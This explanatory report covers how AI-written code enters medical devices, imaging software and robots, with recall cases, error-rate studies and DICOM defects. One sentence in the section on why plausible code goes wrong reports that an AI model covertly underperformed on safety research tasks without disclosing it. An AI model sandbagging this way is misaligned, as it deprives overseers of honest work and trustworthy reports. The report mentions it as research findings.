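# AI-Written Code in Medical Devices and Robots: How One Defect Reaches Many Patients, and How to Guard Against It

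## Medical software, and how AI comes to write it

People use medical software to diagnose, monitor or treat illness. It runs on hospital computers, in bedside machines and on patients' phones. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good part of the world's new code, and some of that code ends up in medicine. AI-written code means code that a language model produced, whether or not a person has read it.

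Three settings, including imaging software and connected devices, cover most of what can go wrong. Imaging software stores, sends and displays pictures of the body. When a radiologist reads a CT scan, a viewer program fetches the images from the hospital's image store (the PACS) and displays them. The radiologist relies on it to show the right patient's images the right way round. Connected devices measure or treat a patient and exchange data with other machines. With an infusion pump, for example, a nurse enters a drug and a rate, software converts the rate into motor movement, and the pump reports to the hospital network.

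In medical robots, software also controls movement. In the usual form of robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console while software translates hand movements into movements of instruments inside the patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026. It also plans a two-day public workshop on systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

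### Why one mistake reaches many patients

If a bearing wears out in one of a hospital's forty infusion pumps, the other thirty-nine keep working. Software does not wear out, but if a programmer or a language model makes an error in a line of code, the manufacturer copies that error into every pump it ships. Each pump will then do the same wrong thing whenever the same condition arises. Engineers call this kind of defect a systematic fault because every copy of the design contains it. The FDA's guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers this contrast in a section titled "Software is Different from Hardware".

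The triggering condition may be rare, which makes these faults hard to catch before release. For example, a tester who tries 1,000 realistic cases has about a 1% chance of finding a hypothetical defect that appears once in 100,000 uses. Once 5,000 units are in service, each running 20 times a day, the defect will appear somewhere about once a day. Any single unit will show it only about once in 14 years, so the staff who see it may well think they made a mistake. Other conditions, such as a date that the program cannot handle, affect every unit at once. A second pump of the same model offers no protection, because it contains the same faulty code.

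Recall records contain entries like this. A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device already in use, and it may be only a software update. One entry from January 2026 concerns Philips's Azurion, an X-ray system that doctors use to guide procedures inside the body. "Under certain conditions", the patient table may move unexpectedly when someone presses the Reset Geometry button, according to RecallCheck's *Browse Device Recalls*, a copy of the FDA's records. Another, from five days earlier, reports a software problem in Monarch, a robotic platform for examining the airways. Nothing links either fault to AI-written code.

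### AI-written code and AI-enabled devices

An AI-enabled device uses a trained model to produce its clinical output, such as marking a suspected bleed on a brain scan or estimating a risk from a heart tracing. This has little bearing on whether AI wrote the device's code. An infusion pump with no AI in it may run code that a language model wrote last month, while an AI-enabled scanner from 2018 almost certainly contains no AI-written code.

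*How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (Innolitics, 2026) counts 2,589 software-only devices that the FDA cleared between 2016 and April 2026, of which 963 are AI-enabled. The other 1,626 are not, but any of the recent ones may contain AI-written code. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds such software for clients and gets it cleared, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

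Evidence about medical devices that use AI is easy to mistake for evidence about AI-written code. For example, a unit of Johnson & Johnson announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons find their way in sinus operations. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to the Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). Raw counts of unconfirmed reports cannot show that the new software caused the rise. Even if it did, that would be evidence about a trained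 model, and would not show whether a person or an AI wrote the surrounding code.

The recall studies are also not evidence about AI-written code. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes one that examined 950 AI-enabled devices and tied 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 such devices and found that those with missing information on their supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

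Trained models and ordinary code also need different checks. A manufacturer judges a trained model by its error rate on a set of test cases and expects it to make some errors. Ordinary code has a specification, a precise statement of what it must do, and any departure from it is a defect that someone can find and correct.

### How AI-written code gets in

AI-written code most obviously enters medical software through manufacturers' own engineers and their contractors. Some use an assistant that suggests lines as they type. Novanta's *Innovation with intent* (2026) describes engineers at the company, which supplies makers of medical and industrial technology, using GitHub Copilot in this way. Others hand more of the work to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little prompting. Innolitics builds FDA-regulated software with agents. Medgate,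 a telemedicine provider with 2.5 million patients, also uses one, according to *Medgate accelerates healthcare innovation with Claude Code*, a customer story published by Anthropic, which sells the agent.

Firms disagree about how well a person must understand the code AI generates. StarFish Medical, which develops devices for other companies, holds that developers should throw away generated code they do not understand, even if it works, because nobody can maintain it and it may do things the developer has not noticed. Innolitics is less concerned with where code comes from, arguing that compliance with medical-device rules depends on the evidence around the code, whoever wrote it. It would therefore keep a model's working prototype as the core of a product, build checks around its inputs and outputs, and then test the whole. It still wants a person to review each change, and it calls code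 that no person has read "dark code".

A manufacturer can also ship AI-written code without using any AI. Almost all modern software contains outside components, and the medical-device rules call a component "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) if it wasn't developed under those rules or its development records are missing. If the volunteers who maintain a free image-decoding library start to use a coding agent, their next release puts AI-written code into every product that includes it. Coding agents make this more common because they pick components themselves. In Innolitics' worked example, cardiologists build a hypothetical heart-failure detector by prompting, and it contains many open-source libraries that nobody has checked.

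However, AI often writes custom code where a programmer would once have used a common library, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. Fewer products then share any one defect, but a fix that one company finds is less likely to help the others.

### Clinicians who build their own tools

The newest route lets people outside the software industry make programs themselves. In "vibe coding", a term from early 2025, a person describes a program in plain language, runs what the model produces, and asks for changes until it seems right. Rifat Atun, a dean at Harvard's school of public health, calls AI "a way to build" in Harvard Chan School's *The hard part isn't vibe coding*, and courses now teach the practice to health workers. One vibe-coding project has produced a radiology viewer. Patients with diabetes were running home-made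 insulin-dosing software well before language models could help them.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) is a review by a group with a range of programming skill, several of them at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It gives the fullest account from people who build software this way, and argues that medicine has many software needs too small for any company to find worth serving. One example is a calculator for eye injections. Patients with some retinal diseases need an injection every 4 to 16 weeks, and the doctor lengthens or shortens the gap according to how the eye is doing. Appointments get delayed, so somebody has to count the weeks since the last injection. A clinician described a page with two date fields to a browser-based AI tool and had a working calculator in under fifteen minutes. It saves about 30 seconds per patient.

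Their other example, the "Cataract Calendar", is more ambitious. It takes the operated eye, the date of surgery and whether the patient has diabetes, and prints a month-by-month schedule of eyedrops. Patients often get these drops wrong, and studies cited in the paper put average dose compliance at 50%. The calendar began at a 2024 hackathon and had not yet reached pilot testing with patients when the paper was written.

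The paper argues that people should not use vibe coding to build high-stakes regulated devices, or anything whose failure could harm a patient, unless someone with the right technical knowledge takes part. It sorts lower-risk tools into three tiers.

| Tier | What the tool does | What the authors ask for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serves its builder only; no patient data, no bearing on clinical decisions | The builder's own testing, with a record of prompts | Date or interval calculator |
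| 2 | Serves a team; may shape clinical work indirectly | A second person to review the logic, a named maintainer, notice to the IT department | Scheduling tool, image segmentation tool |
| 3 | Faces patients, handles identifiable data, or may influence clinical decisions directly | Formal validation and institutional review before use; professional developers strongly advised | Risk calculator, patient chatbot |

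The scheme is sensible, but the boundaries between its tiers are not always clear. The injection calculator is in tier 1, although the doctor uses its result to decide when to inject next. The low rating is justified because the calculation is simple and its only user checked the code and outputs by hand. An image segmentation tool, which outlines structures on a scan, seems out of place in tier 2 if anyone measures the outlined area. A tool's audience can also grow, as when colleagues ask for copies of a personal calculator and it becomes a departmental one. The paper recommends stronger safeguards as the audience grows, and warns of "shadow IT", software that staff use without the institution's knowledge. Hospitals that write software may also have legal duties, which vary by country.

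A department at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York has gone further and put such a tool into daily clinical use. Wang, Beaudry and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, describe how a physicist with no experience of web development replaced the program that tracks the department's radioactive seeds, which doctors implant in or near tumours. For each feature, the coding agent drew up a plan in plain language, the physicist corrected and approved it, the agent wrote all the code, and the physicist tried out the result. The job took about 13 hours and 115 prompts. Five colleagues gave the new program a median usability score of 95 out of 100, against 32.5 for the old one.

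The study offers less evidence about the code's correctness than about its usability. It acknowledges that no outside engineer reviewed the code and that there were no automated tests. It limits its conclusion to low-risk operational tools and excludes dose calculation. Yet in one trial of how easily others could maintain the program, a colleague with minimal coding experience changed the equation for radioactive decay with one prompt, in under ten minutes.

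This inventory involves physics because the seeds decay at different rates. The department stocks iodine-125, which loses half its activity in about 59 days, and palladium-103, which does so in about 17. A program that applied the iodine figure to palladium seeds would show 82% of their activity remaining on day 17, when the correct figure was 50%. The paper reports no such error, but a tool that lets anyone change an equation in ten minutes also lets them introduce an error that quickly.

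### How much code AI writes

The available figures are respondents' estimates from surveys by companies that sell code-checking or security tools. In a 2026 Sonar survey, developers said AI had generated or helped with 42% of the code they add to their projects, and they expected the share to pass 60% by 2027. A Checkmarx survey of 2,350 developers and security managers put the AI-generated share of code in live use at 49% in 2025, according to *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because "helped with" can mean anything from writing a whole module to finishing one line. Coding agents have improved a great deal since these surveys, and the true share is probably higher now.

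No one appears to have published a comparable share for medical-device companies. The closest evidence is a 2025 RunSafe Security survey of people who work on embedded software, which runs inside machines. Help Net Security reports that 83% had put AI-generated code into live systems, either broadly or in limited cases. According to Automation Magazine's *RunSafe Security Releases 2025 AI in Embedded Systems Report*, the survey covered a little over 200 professionals in the US, the UK and Germany, and the sectors using such code include medical devices. But RunSafe gives no separate medical figure, and a team that used one generated function would count towards the 83%.

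A survey for Propel Software suggests lower use of AI. Only 24% of medical-device companies said they used it in their product processes, half the rate in high tech, according to 24x7's *Medical Device Industry Lags AI Adoption, Product Operations Survey Finds*. But the question was about product operations, so respondents may not have counted engineers' use of coding assistants. It seems safe to conclude that some devices on the market contain AI-written code, but nobody outside the companies knows how many do, or in which parts.

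### Whether it has hurt anyone

News and web searches in December 2026 turned up no recall and no patient injury that anyone has publicly attributed to AI-written code.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The FDA's recall data, in the copy that AI Analytics (2026) publishes, list the product, firm, reason, root cause and date, but not how the code was written. Innolitics adds that the FDA never receives the code, only the documents and test evidence that describe it. If a model's mistake caused a recall, the entry would look like the one for the Azurion table. The documented injuries from medical software therefore come almost entirely from programs that people wrote, or whose authorship is unknown. These injuries are good evidence of what a defect can do to a patient, but they can't be used to estimate how often a language model produces one.

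The closest case in health care so far is a loss of privacy. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found about 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other items made with AI coding tools, and about 5,000 of them exposed potentially sensitive information, according to eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*. One, a hospital app, exposed staff schedules, patient complaints and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

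Outside medicine, people have begun to name AI-written code as the cause of failures. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) reports that a developer was fired after AI-generated code brought down a live system. The company had strongly encouraged staff to use AI coding tools. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of a press report, so it is weak evidence for the details.

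## Estimating how often AI-written code is wrong, and in what ways

Recall records can't be used to calculate an error rate for language models, so the available rates come from research on general software, such as web applications and open-source tools. None of the studies below measured code from a marketed medical device, and several tested models that their makers have since replaced.

### A program that a model wrote alone

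The most detailed record of a recent coding agent at work comes from a single project. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) documents the history of a 21,000-line Python program that Claude wrote over several weeks. The program works out the format of data that Apple's software stores. Claude also wrote the program's 1,467 tests, and no person wrote any of the code.

Most studies look only at commits, the versions of code that a developer saves to a project's history, so they miss mistakes fixed before saving. Leith searched the session logs for places where a test failed, Claude edited something, and the test then passed. In some of these cases, Claude had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. A model separated those from the real errors, and a person checked every case it classed as a defect.

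Logs survived for 105 events in which Claude generated code. In 15 of them (14.3%), Claude made a genuine error and fixed it before committing. Of these 15 errors, 8 were in the test and 4 were in the program itself. In the other 3, Claude changed the program correctly but did not update a test that depended on the change.

Four errors in 105 events is a rate of 3.8%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 9%. The count includes only errors that the tests caught, and Claude wrote the tests. If the tests catch 80% of the program's defects, about one more got through in the same 105 events. If they catch half, about four more did. Nobody knows which is closer. There is also no human figure to compare with the 14.3%, because nobody records the mistakes that programmers fix before they commit.

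Leith also checked about 3,900 of Claude's statements to its user against the code and the logs. About 94% of simple factual reports, such as how many tests had passed, were right, as were about 90% of explanations of what had caused a problem. Because one reply can contain many statements, more than a fifth of replies had at least one error. The physicist who built the seed inventory at Memorial Sloan Kettering was relying on replies like these.

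### Errors that show and errors that don't

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes AI tools make when writing code into 87 types. The mistakes come from 230 commits in which developers said they were fixing an AI tool's error, 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT had made a visible mistake, and interviews with 20 people who code with AI. Because the study collected only mistakes, it gives no error rate.

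Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research literature in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and have since extended the review to June 2026. Of 126 peer-reviewed studies, 83% reported functional bugs, where the code gives a wrong result or does the wrong job, and 48% reported syntax bugs, where it breaks the rules of the programming language. These percentages are shares of studies, so they don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong.

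Sorting defects by how they come to light helps someone who must decide whether code is fit for use. Some code does not run because the model left out a bracket or called a function that does not exist. About a quarter of the cases that Tufano and colleagues collected were errors of this general kind. The first attempt to run the program usually exposes them. But Python reports a missing function only when the program reaches that line, so an invented function in a rarely used branch, such as the handling of a lost network connection, can go unnoticed until the connection fails.

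Other code runs but fails a test. Coding agents run tests and revise their work, so they remove many of these defects before a person sees them, and developers remove more. Tufano and colleagues found that the model's whole approach was wrong in 54 cases from chats but only 7 from commits, probably because people rarely commit code that is visibly wrong.

The remaining defects are in code that runs, passes every test and is still wrong. Suppose a hospital developer asks a model for a function that finds a patient's most recent laboratory result:

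```python
def latest_result(results):
    """Return the patient's most recent lab result."""
    return max(results, key=lambda r: r["date"])
```

The function returns the result with the highest date. If the laboratory system stores dates as text in the form 2026-12-03, the function works. If the system puts the day first, as in 03/12/2026, Python compares the text one character at a time and ranks 28/11/2026 above 03/12/2026, because 2 is higher than 0. A test that uses results from 3 and 5 December passes. But a doctor who looks up a patient's potassium on 4 December may see a normal value from 28 November when the newest result is dangerously high.

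Defects like this matter most in medicine because they can reach patients unnoticed. Developers would catch a crash before release, but the faulty date function would go to every hospital that installs the software. The number on the screen would be a real result for the right patient, so the doctor would have no reason to doubt it. Tufano and colleagues interviewed 20 people who work with AI-written code, and 19 said that it contains subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading.

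Better models may not improve this proportion. Across OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Gao and colleagues found that simple mistakes became less common while logic errors persisted. They advise caution because researchers have studied some models far more than others. GPT-4o is also old by now. If the pattern still holds, silent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining defects, even if the total number of defects falls.

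### Why plausible code comes out wrong

Tufano and colleagues could identify the cause of the mistake in 186 cases. They attributed 116 to the model and 70 to the user's prompt. The most common single cause was a request that left out a requirement, which accounted for 43 cases. Another 24 requests were ambiguous.

A model rarely stops when a requirement is missing. It makes an assumption, usually a common one, and writes code that looks as finished as it would with full information. In the laboratory example, nobody told the model how the system stores dates. In a real case, a developer used ChatGPT to build a program that reads shop receipts. Each time the developer showed it a line in a new format, ChatGPT patched the program to fit that line, relying on assumptions that later caused crashes.

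Sometimes the missing piece is a value that the model has no way to obtain. GitHub Copilot updated a project to a new version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and made up the checksum that the project uses to verify the download. This error was fairly safe, because the script would have rejected the download. If a model made up a calibration constant for a sensor, there might be no check to catch it.

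Models also misuse libraries, the ready-made code that programs call on. Tufano and colleagues counted 69 calls to functions or attributes that did not exist, 36 uses of the wrong function, and 32 uses of the right function with the wrong inputs. A program crashes when it calls a function that does not exist, but it may keep running when it misuses a real one. In one chat, ChatGPT wrote a program to detect the Caps Lock key and gave the keyboard library the number 20, which stands for the letter T in that library. The line is valid code, so someone would notice the mistake only by trying the keys.

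The third cause is that some conventions are rare in models' training data. One model wrote a program for Nvidia graphics chips and used the marker `__global` where the chips' programming language requires `__global__`, the sort of mistake a model makes when it has seen little of a language. Three of the interviewees, who worked in specialised fields such as hospitals, said that AI often struggled there because it had seen too few examples. Gao and colleagues report that models do better in languages that make up more of their training data. The research they reviewed is skewed towards Python too, with about half of the studies using it and 4% using C, in which engineers write much of the software inside devices.

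Finally, a model can lose a requirement during a long session. Tufano and colleagues traced 28 cases to this. In one, a developer asked ChatGPT for a method that sets every value to a sensible default. When the developer then asked it to cover more types of data, ChatGPT did so but dropped the default methods from the new version. A dose limit could disappear the same way, and a developer who tested only the new feature would not notice. Long sessions make this more likely because coding tools condense the earlier conversation to make room, which can lose details.

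As far as anyone can tell, the model in all of these cases was doing the task as well as it could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, but the finding did not concern medical code.

### Security flaws and coding rules

Security flaws often go unnoticed too, because the code works correctly for honest users. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 programming tasks to seven AI tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. They found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting pieces of Python code, and rated almost all of them high or critical in severity. Depending on the tool, between 73% and 90% of the pieces had at least one vulnerability.

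These percentages are much too high to use as a rate for ordinary code. The researchers took the tasks from a set designed to invite well-known security weaknesses, and the tools are old. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities were the same mistake, leaving a debugging mode switched on in a web application. The researchers also used GPT-4o, one of the tools under test, to look for half of the weakness types.

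IBM's watsonx had written a function that passed a web address from the user straight to the operating system, which would let an attacker run their own commands. In a small follow-up, the researchers added an instruction to "validate and sanitize the input", and watsonx wrote a safer version. The first prompt had not stated this requirement, as in the other cases above. A hospital that asks a model for a patient portal without mentioning security takes the same risk.

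MISRA C++ is a set of coding rules for critical systems, written originally for the motor industry. It forbids constructs that are legal in C++ but ambiguous or risky. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for code that calculates checksums and told them to comply fully with MISRA C++. Each produced between 52 and 69 lines. An automatic checker found between 13 and 67 violations in each answer, and the answer with the fewest violations, from DeepSeek, did not compile.

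The most common violation, accounting for 44 of the 155, was an automatic conversion between numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't. In an 8-bit number, this can turn −1 into 255, which could set a motor to the wrong speed. But a violation is only a warning of a possible problem. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one harmless line of test data, and when Umer pointed out another violation, ChatGPT fixed it. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used a single prompt and models from early 2025, and today's agents can run a rule checker themselves and correct what it reports.

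### Code that controls hardware

Embedded code, also called firmware, controls a device's hardware by reading and writing registers, which are numbered locations in a chip that might switch on a motor or hold a sensor's latest reading. A program that writes to the wrong register is still a valid program, so firmware can compile and load onto the chip without errors but fail on the real hardware (*EmbedGym*, 2026).

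Earlier tests of AI-written firmware often missed such failures, according to the same paper. One benchmark checks only that the code compiles and contains the names of the expected functions. Another loads the code onto a real circuit board but judges it by the messages the code prints, so a program could pass by printing "motor stopped" while the motor kept turning. EmbedGym instead gives an agent simulated hardware on which to run and debug its code. People approve the hardware specification at the start and check reference programs on physical boards at the end.

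*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) criticizes a different practice, judging a model on its first attempt. It argues that a good test should also measure how well a model uses feedback, because engineers and agents both revise their work. Scoring only the first attempt may make an agent look worse than it is, whereas scoring firmware on whether it compiles makes the firmware look better than it is. Neither score measures how often an agent's firmware would fail in a pump.

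### Whether people do better

People also write defective code. The largest comparison of AI-written and human-written code in real projects is *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026). It covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, made in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five coding agents made 33,596 of them and people made 4,027. Kraishan counted how many of the accepted changes the projects reversed within 90 days.

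The projects reversed 11.5% of the changes that people made, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, another agent. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. The choice of agent therefore made more difference than whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Agents' changes were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern (2.9% against 4.6%).

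This is good evidence that AI-written code does not routinely fail once it is in use. However, people chose which tasks to give agents and may have picked easier ones. Reversals are also a poor measure of the defects that matter most here, which are the ones nobody has noticed.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, matched the tasks more closely. They took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and had three AI models write their own versions from each function's written description. Automatic checkers scanned all the human and AI versions without running them. The table shows the share of functions in which the security checker found at least one problem.

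| Language | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, people did better than every model, though only narrowly in one case. In C, however, the checker reported more high-severity problems in human-written code (13,565) than in any model's code (5,941 to 11,491). Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models wrote fewer of those but more race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A manufacturer that moves its firmware from human to AI authors might therefore need to change what its reviewers look for.

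Most of the models in the study are old, and the OpenAI model for Python and Java is GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, drawn from those that had caused the most trouble before. The checkers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third, but these rates are not typical because of how the tasks were chosen. The checkers report risky patterns as well as actual errors. In C, their most common warning about human-written code was that a function takes two neighbouring inputs of the same type, which a programmer might swap by accident.

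Controlled experiments with programmers are rarer, and the two that Morkonda and colleagues describe had different results. In one, developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than developers without one. In the other, which used low-level tasks in C, there was no significant difference.

A fair comparison would assign tasks at random to experienced programmers and to a current agent, and give both the same specification and surrounding code. Both would test and revise as they normally do. Other people would then run the finished code against tests that neither side had seen, and rate each remaining defect by the harm it could cause. For the comparison to be useful for medicine, the tasks would have to come from medical software, including code that controls real hardware. None of these studies comes close to meeting all these conditions, and no such comparison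 appears to exist for medical-device code.

A manufacturer can still measure its own error rate. It could log the errors its engineers and agents make before they commit code, as Leith did for Claude, and plant known defects in the code to see how many the tests catch. With both figures, it could estimate how many defects the tests miss.

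## Tracing a defect through medical imaging software

Suppose a woman's CT scan for stomach pain happens to show a mass in her left kidney. The scanner sends a stack of cross-sectional images, called slices, to the hospital's image archive (PACS). Viewing software fetches them for a radiologist, who examines and measures the mass, and a surgeon may plan an operation from the same images. Different companies may have written the software for each stage, and a mistake in any of it can change her treatment.

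The programs share files in DICOM, the international standard for storing and exchanging medical images and their descriptive data. Each file holds a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and a header of labelled fields. A program can draw a convincing picture of two kidneys from the grid alone, but it needs the header to work out whose kidneys they are, which is the left one, and how large and dense the mass is. If it misreads a field, the picture will usually still look convincing, so most imaging defects give no obvious sign.

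For one slice of this scan, the most important fields might look like this:

| DICOM field | Example value | What a program uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | 10482 | Attaching the image to the right person |
| Study and Series Instance UID | Long unique numbers | Keeping the slices of one scan together |
| Image Position (Patient) | −204.4, −204.4, −95 | Placing the first pixel in the body, in mm |
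| Image Orientation (Patient) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | Working out which way the rows and columns run |
| Pixel Spacing | 0.8, 0.8 | Turning pixels into mm |
| Rescale Slope, Rescale Intercept | 1, −1000 | Turning stored numbers into physical units |

Most of the evidence on imaging defects comes from recalls, and none of the entries below identifies the code as AI-written.

### Keeping images with the right patient

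A PACS files each image under the identifiers in its header. DICOM allows the Patient ID to be empty, and two hospitals can give the same ID to different people. If the hospitals later combine their archives, a program that matches on this ID alone will put both people's scans in one record. A developer who tests with one hospital's data would never see this error. In February 2025 a manufacturer began a recall because its software could merge the records of unrelated people without notifying the user, according to *psur report*, an online list of FDA recall reasons for image-processing software.

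A viewer can also show the wrong patient even when the PACS has filed everything correctly. In GE HealthCare's AW Server, a user picks a patient from a worklist and opens an application to view the scan. The application may instead open the previous patient's scan without warning, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026). GE calls this a "context synchronization issue", which suggests that the worklist and the application each keep their own record of the current patient and one sometimes misses an update. The recall covers 340 servers in about 50 countries. Until it has a fix, GE asks users to check the patient's name, ID and date of birth before reading a scan.

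Merge PACS had a similar fault. Its thumbnail bar could show one patient's images while another patient's study was open, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026), which covers 53 units. The FDA attributes the fault to a software design change, so a revision probably introduced it into a program that had worked before. A coding agent can cause a similar fault if it drops a requirement during a long session.

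Some mismatches occur only after an unusual event. *psur report* lists mint Lesion, a program for reading cancer scans. If a workstation loses its connection to the server during a reading, it may in rare cases link information to the wrong patient. A tester with a reliable office network might never trigger this.

Someone can also alter a PACS on purpose. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA issued a Class 2 recall, its middle category, for Intelerad's IntelePACS in November 2026. A flaw lets attackers take over an administrator's session, then change or delete studies and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it prepared a patch. An attacker who can edit a study could in principle edit its header too, and a changed patient number or intercept would be harder to notice than a missing scan.

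### Left and right

DICOM gives positions in millimetres along three axes fixed to the patient's body. The x-axis runs towards the patient's left, the y-axis towards the back and the z-axis towards the head. To locate the mass, a program starts at the position of the first pixel and moves along the rows and columns. If the centre of the mass is at column 330 and row 300, counting from 0, then:

- x = −204.4 + 330 × 0.8 = 59.6 mm
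- y = −204.4 + 300 × 0.8 = 35.6 mm

The mass is therefore about 60 mm to the left of the centre and 36 mm behind it, in the left kidney.

Research software often uses another file format, NIfTI, in which x runs towards the patient's right and y towards the front. The same point in NIfTI has x = −59.6 and y = −35.6, so a program that converts between the formats must reverse both signs. If it copies the numbers unchanged, the body turns halfway around its long axis and the spine appears at the front, which a developer would probably notice.

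The main danger is a partial repair. If a developer tells a coding agent that the picture is upside down, the agent may reverse only the front-to-back axis. The spine then returns to its proper place and the picture looks normal, but it is now a mirror image that shows the mass in the right kidney instead of the left. The program reports no error because the file is valid.

A radiologist looking at a whole slice of the abdomen would probably notice the liver on the wrong side. The error would be much harder to notice in images of the brain or a knee, or in a view cropped to one kidney. A surgical planning tool that shows only the kidney and its blood vessels might give no sign of it.

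The True 3D Viewer, made by EchoPixel, displays CT and MRI scans as three-dimensional objects. It may show a scan with the wrong patient side, which could lead to a misdiagnosis or the wrong surgical plan, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TRUE 3D VIEWER SYSTEM* (2025). Only nine systems were affected, and only with Enhanced Multi-frame files. The FDA attributes the fault to software design but doesn't give the specific mistake. A likely explanation is that the software was written for older DICOM files, which each hold one slice and give its orientation directly in the header. An Enhanced Multi-frame file holds a whole series and stores the orientation inside nested groups of fields. A program written for the older layout won't find the orientation where it looks, and if it then assumes the usual value, it will be right for most patients.

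EchoPixel asked customers to look back for patients who might need another assessment. The dates in the record conflict, so it is hard to tell how long the fault lasted. The recall starts in April 2016, the FDA posted it in May 2025, and the notice to customers is dated March 2026.

Stacking slices in reverse order can also mirror a body. Programs sometimes sort files by name, which puts "IM10" before "IM2" and obviously scrambles the stack. An exactly reversed stack is harder to spot because every slice still looks right. If a program builds a three-dimensional model from it, the model comes out upside down, and when the user turns it the right way up, left and right are swapped. To avoid this, a program should sort slices by their position in the body, calculated from Image Position and Image Orientation. The frames of a moving image can also end up in the wrong order. *psur report* includes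 a March 2026 recall concerning Vue Motion, a viewer that could play frames out of sequence.

### Measuring length

The radiologist now draws a line across the mass. If the line covers 50 pixels and each pixel is 0.8 mm wide, the mass is 40 mm across. Suppose a developer asked a model to make images load faster on tablets, and the model's code shrinks each slice from 512 pixels across to 256. The line now covers 25 pixels, each 1.6 mm wide. If the code still uses the 0.8 mm width in the header, the viewer shows 20 mm. The picture looks the same as before, but a doctor is more likely to monitor a 20 mm mass than to operate on it.

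Pixel Spacing holds two numbers, the distance between rows and then the distance between columns. Code that swaps them still works on most CT images, where the two are nearly always equal, but other images can have pixels that are not square. *psur report* describes a recalled viewer, XERO, that misplaced reference lines on such images. These lines mark where one image crosses another, so a doctor could look for an abnormality at the wrong level of the body.

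The program needs a third number, the distance between slices, which can differ from the value in the obvious field, Slice Thickness. Scanners often produce overlapping slices, for example 5 mm thick but only 2.5 mm apart. A mass that appears in 16 of these slices is about 40 mm long, but a program that multiplies 16 by the thickness gives 80 mm. The program should calculate the spacing from the slices' positions instead.

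Viewers also let doctors cut through the stack at any angle. In the scan above, with slices 2.5 mm apart, ten steps across the body cover 8 mm and ten steps towards the head cover 25 mm, so the length of a step on a tilted cut depends on its direction. The viewer in Intelerad's InteleShare could show wrong lengths when a user rotated such a view, according to Health Canada's *InteleShare™*. RegDataLab's *Z-0941-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of the FDA's record for the same defect, gives the quantity as 924 and says the error occurs only when the user has opened the image in this viewer, is looking at a reconstructed view, and has rotated it by hand. A test of the ruler on an ordinary slice would therefore miss the defect.

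Ordinary X-rays need a different method because the beam spreads out on its way through the body, making the picture larger than the anatomy. If the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector and a bone is 100 mm in front of the detector, the bone appears 11% too large. Image viewers therefore let users calibrate the scale against an object of known size. Merge's eFilm Workstation gave wrong measurements on one type of X-ray image and left off the label showing that someone had calibrated the image, according to a 2016 FDA recall.

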